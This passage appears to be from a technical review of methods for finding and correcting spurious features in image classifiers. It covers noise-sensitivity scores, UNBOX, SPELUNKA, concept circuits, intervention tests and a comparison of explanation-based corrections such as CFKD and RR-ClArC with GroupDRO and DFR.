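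This produced 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-feature pairs. For 357 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and for 15 classes, all five were. One feature that probably responds to mountains was spurious for Alpine ibex, marmots and skis, but core for valleys and volcanoes.

To mark these features in more images, the researchers used heat maps for the 260 training images of each class in which a feature was strongest. Workers checked 15 images per class-feature pair and confirmed that the heat maps marked the same thing for 96.48% of the core pairs but only 86.83% of the spurious ones. For about one spurious pair in eight, the heat maps may not mark the intended cue.

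The labels describe what one robust network detects, so another network may rely on different features. The 643 classes without a spurious label may also have spurious features outside the top five. A single cue can also be spread over several features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* instead examined per-class components, combinations of internal features calculated separately for each class. For example, if one feature responds to red plastic and another to small perches, a component that combines them might represent a bird feeder better than either alone.

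Singla and colleagues used the heat maps to test 42 pretrained models. They added noise outside the core regions and measured the remaining accuracy, which they call core accuracy. Models with the same accuracy on ordinary images could have very different core accuracies. Transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were, and CLIP transformers used without further training were highly susceptible.

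They also trained networks on images with noise added outside the core regions, and penalized gradients there. This raised core accuracy by 12 points and ordinary accuracy by 0.58 points. But core accuracy is also measured on images with noise outside the core regions, so some of the gain may come just from training on noisy images.

### Noise on the object or the background

With outlines of whole objects, researchers can compare objects and backgrounds without first identifying any internal features. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes. They merged these classes into ten broad ones, such as "ship" and "bird", and retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise them. All the networks reached at least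 90% accuracy on unaltered images.

The researchers then added random noise either to the object or to its background. With about 5,000 test images, seven noise strengths and ten repetitions, this came to roughly 350,000 trials per network. They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise on the background.

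The denominator corrects for a network's general robustness to noise. A network with 80% accuracy with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects has a score of 0.20 / (2 × 0.30), or 0.33. A network with 95% and 85% has a smaller gap but a higher score, 0.10 / (2 × 0.10), or 0.5, because its high average accuracy leaves less room for a gap.

On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but for ships and birds the reverse was often true. To see which parts of the background mattered, Moayeri and colleagues looked for images in which Grad-CAM scored the background highest relative to the object. In these images, Grad-CAM highlighted water around ships, and branches and feeders near birds.

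But the average overlap between the Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar for all models, although the noise test had found large differences between them. Attribution maps helped identify possible cues here, but they weren't useful for measuring how much each network depended on the background.

Adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below that of ordinary ResNets, and Singla and colleagues also found them more sensitive to spurious features. Robust networks tend to have cleaner gradient maps, so a clean outline of the object in such a map is not evidence that the network ignores the background.

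The results for transformers are less consistent. With weak noise, transformers sometimes relied more on the background than ResNets did, but they became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased. DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, was much more sensitive to backgrounds than ordinary vision transformers trained on a larger dataset. Whether transformers rely more on backgrounds than convolutional networks therefore depends on the training and the noise level.

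Noisy images, like masked ones, differ from the images the network was trained on, so adding noise to the background might disrupt a prediction even if the network never learned to use the background.

### Groups of errors

If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, its mistakes should include many cows on other ground. Some methods therefore group a classifier's errors in an embedding space, where each image is a list of numbers and similar images have similar lists. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so the phrases nearest a group, such as "a cow on a beach", can describe it.

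Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe two methods for finding spurious features across a whole dataset. Domino finds groups of images on which a classifier does badly and describes each group with phrases near it in the embedding space. Distill finds a direction in the embedding space associated with errors, then lists the phrases that align most closely with that direction.

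Both methods need labelled images that the classifier gets wrong, and a random test set may contain too few of them to form a cluster. If every cow in the test set stood on grass, there might be no such errors to group. Errors can also cluster for reasons other than a spurious feature, such as poor lighting.

### Searching with words

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) works without photographs. It uses only the probability that a classifier assigns to a chosen class, so it can test commercial classifiers whose developers keep the network and training data private.

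The search starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the phrase into a picture, and the classifier gives the probability that the picture belongs to the class. One language model suggests changes based on whether the probability is rising and how much further it has to rise, and a second language model rewrites the phrase. The program also makes pictures from single words in the best phrases and keeps the five words that score highest. It stops once the classifier has predicted the class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps.

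In a ResNet50, the class "snorkel" responded to water, waves and sea animals. In a vision transformer, "space bar" responded to scenes of people typing, even when the key was not visible, and "library" often responded to classrooms.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the words could help correct a classifier. On Waterbirds, the search found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used these words with CLIP to sort the training images into groups, then trained a new network with GroupDRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

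| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| GroupDRO with groups from UNBOX | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| GroupDRO with true groups | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The words were therefore almost as useful as the true group labels on these datasets. This correction needs the training images, although the search for the words doesn't.

The image generator can make the results harder to interpret by adding objects that the prompt doesn't mention. A picture generated from the word "ocean" might contain a diver with a snorkel, so a high score would not show that water alone is enough. The search also works less well for cues that are hard to put into words. It often failed to settle on a description of howler monkeys, which tend to be pictured against dense leaves with subtle textures. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, so a full search of 1,000 steps would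 take more than four hours for one class.

Parent and colleagues use captions of real photographs instead. Their method, SPELUNKA, tests models that rank images by how well they match a search phrase. One program captions every image in a collection, and another extracts the objects, settings and descriptions it mentions. For each of these items e, they calculate

Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images that mention e − share of all images that mention e

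A search for "person" with the model AIMV2 ranked the images in FairFace, a collection of face photographs. "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points. Of 15 associations from several models that were checked on a second collection of faces, 14 were in the same direction.

Captioning errors need not reverse these results. If the captioning program mentions an item for a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the measured difference is on average α − β times the true one. Suppose 30% of the top-ranked images and 10% of all images show a smile. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the measured shares are 21.5% and 10.5%, so a true difference of 20 points is measured as 11.

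But this assumes that the captioning program is equally reliable for both sets. If the top-ranked photographs show larger faces, the program may detect more of their smiles. An association can also arise because the model responds to centred or well-lit faces rather than to smiles, and smiling faces are more often centred or well lit.

### Concept circuits

Some methods look for candidate spurious features in the network's weights. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied vision transformers by training a second network to imitate part of each layer's computation. The second network has 6,144 patterns, or concepts, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. A concept circuit is a diagram of how concepts in earlier layers influence those in later ones.

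The strength of a connection depends on what concept s adds to the layers in between and what concept t responds to:

w = (sum of the vectors that s adds) · (the vector that t responds to)

If s adds (2, 0, 1) and t responds to (1, 3, 0), the strength is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. These vectors are the same for every image, so the calculation doesn't require averaging over a large dataset.

To find spurious features, the researchers first identified the concept that most influenced a class's logit. Then, using photographs of the class from three datasets, they looked for other concepts that were strongly connected to that one but rarely active in the same images. Their two examples, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, match cues that *Spurious Features Everywhere* had identified by a different method.

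The rule could miss some of the most important spurious features. If 95% of the cows in all three datasets stand on grass, grass will often be active together with the cow concept. The rule would then classify grass as "causal", the category for strongly connected concepts that are often active together. Chen and colleagues also warn that strong connections can arise by accident between concepts that rarely appear together, which would look just like spurious features.

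They did test whether the connections matter in general, using 50 ImageNet classes. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, they replaced the ten most important concepts for each class with their average values. They chose these concepts by combining connection strength with how often concepts were active together. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, whereas replacing random concepts lowered it to 66%. This supports the circuits as a description of the network, but doesn't show how much graffiti affects the prediction "freight car".

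On Waterbirds, they compared the circuits for images with land and water backgrounds and removed the concepts that appeared in only one. For a classifier built on CLIP, this raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71% and lowered it on landbirds over land from 98% to 95%. Removing random concepts reduced accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%. They don't report accuracy for birds over water, which the same change might have hurt more. The procedure also requires images sorted by background, so someone must already know the spurious feature.

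### Testing a candidate by intervention

All these methods can find a cue that the network doesn't use but that often appears alongside one it does. Horse photos with a photographer's tag might also be better lit and taken from closer up. To find out which cue the network uses, researchers have to change one cue in an image, leave everything else alone and see how the prediction changes.

Suppose a classifier answers "horse" for 97% of horse photographs that contain a tag, but for only 88% of those without one. This is weak evidence that it relies on the tag, because the photographs may differ in other ways. A researcher therefore removes the tag from 100 photographs of horses and adds it to 100 photographs of cows. She also tests the cow photographs with a plain patch of the same size in place of the tag, to check whether any change in that corner would have a similar effect. The table shows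 how many photographs the classifier calls "horse".

| Photographs | Unchanged | Tag removed | Tag added | Plain patch added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 horses with a tag | 97 | 93 | – | – |
| 100 cows without a tag | 4 | – | 64 | 7 |

Removing the tag changes the total by only four, because the horses are usually recognisable without it. But adding it to cows raises the number classified as "horse" by 60. The plain patch accounts for only three of these, so the other 57 seem to depend on the tag. The researcher would have greatly underestimated how much the tag can affect the classifier if she had only tried removing it.

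Researchers can also swap cues, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did with ImageNet backgrounds. Cues without a clear location, such as a colour cast or the direction of an X-ray, are harder to change because researchers can't cut them out of a picture, and software that generates a new version may alter core features too. Delzer and Bender generated altered pictures of tissue samples that looked plausible to them, but they lacked the medical expertise to judge whether the changes were realistic.

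An intervention also can't show whether the network should ignore the cue. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, whose flame is not part of the matchstick but may be bright enough to hide it. The flame is then good evidence that a match is there.

### Correction with few minority images

Delzer and Bender tested whether researchers can find and correct spurious features when very few images go against the usual pattern. They used five sources of images.

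| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Does the person have blond hair? | Whether the person is labelled male or female |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from one of two hospitals |
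| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class, which left two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature and 98% of the other lacked it, which left one minority group. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images, which researchers use to choose between versions of a network. Follicles kept its natural imbalance and had at least 93 training images per group.

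The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset in the ordinary way, then tried five methods to correct it. Two were GroupDRO and DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups. They describe the other three, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, as explanation-based. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal values that represents the spurious feature, and gives every image the same value along it. For example, if the direction is the first of two coordinates and images without the feature average 1 there, (5, 2) becomes (1, 2). RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction, but trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along it. CFKD generates copies of each image with small changes that reverse the network's prediction, and a teacher then labels them. If only the watermark has changed and the person still isn't smiling, the copy goes into the training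 set as "not smiling".

All the methods except CFKD need group labels, and the table shows their results with the true labels. The figures are average group accuracies in per cent, so each group counts equally regardless of its size.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
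| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
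| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it didn't improve average group accuracy, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy there to 75.6%.

### Labels from SpRAy

In practice, nobody may have labelled the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. These are the average results on those five, in per cent:

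| Method | True group labels | SpRAy's group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| GroupDRO | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 85.0 | 85.0 |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC kept most of their benefit even though many of the labels were wrong. On the symmetric version of Smiling, SpRAy's group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark contained 30 images, but only six belonged there, and SpRAy missed the other four of the ten images in the true group. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect.

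These labels also required a lot of human judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers plotted the maps and marked the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and already knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features the researchers had not intended. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few samples partly covered by a black bar, all from the same class. In Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. These groupings failed to label hospitals or gender, but the network may have been using the bar or the background, in which case SpRAy would have found a spurious feature nobody was looking for. The researchers had no labels for these features and did not test them.

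### Why so few images cause trouble

SpRAy works only if the maps in a minority group resemble one another, and ten varied faces or tissue samples may be too few to show a clear pattern. Most of the uncorrected networks classified all their minority training images correctly but did badly on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training images. A network may recognise each memorised image by a different detail, which would make the maps even less alike.

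Memorisation limited DFR as well. On most datasets, it retrained the last layer on only 32 images, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so there was little error to correct. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender wanted all the methods to use the same data.

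Choosing the best version of a corrected network was also difficult. With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A symmetric dataset has four minority validation images, so a network that is right on half of all minority images has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting all four right. If researchers try 100 settings that produce networks this poor, about six will score 100% by luck. A much better network that is right 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time.

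This seems to have affected the results. With SpRAy's labels on the symmetric version of Smiling, the chosen version of RR-ClArC had an average group accuracy of 57.0%, although another of the 20 best candidates would have roughly matched the 68.7% achieved with true labels. On the symmetric version of Squares, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), even though the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Differences of several points between methods on one dataset may therefore be due to chance. GroupDRO was probably less vulnerable to this problem because it has fewer settings to choose from.

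### Do explanations help with correction?

Delzer and Bender concluded that explanation-based methods generally corrected classifiers better than DFR and GroupDRO. This is consistent with the failures of individual attribution maps, because the three successful methods don't use those maps to make the correction. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use group labels to find a direction inside the network, and CFKD uses altered images. Attribution maps were used only in SpRAy, the least reliable part of the process.

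CFKD had an important advantage in these tests because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead of correcting the biased one. A human teacher would be more realistic, but would have to judge four altered copies of every image, or about 4,000 copies for most of these datasets. Bender helped invent CFKD, so an independent test would be valuable.

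GroupDRO and DFR may do better under other conditions. The researchers applied GroupDRO to networks that had already learned the spurious feature, although it normally replaces ordinary training from the start. They also trained only one uncorrected network per dataset, so the results don't show how much the ranking would vary between networks. Bell and colleagues found that rankings of such remedies can also change between benchmarks.

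Comparing the datasets suggests that SpRAy's performance depends more on the type of spurious feature than on the richness of the images. Smiling and Blond both use CelebA photographs shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. SpRAy produced usable, though poor, labels for the watermark in one version of Smiling, but no usable labels for gender in either version of Blond. A watermark stays in one place, while a network might recognise gender from a beard, make-up, hairstyle or chin shape, each of which would produce a different map.
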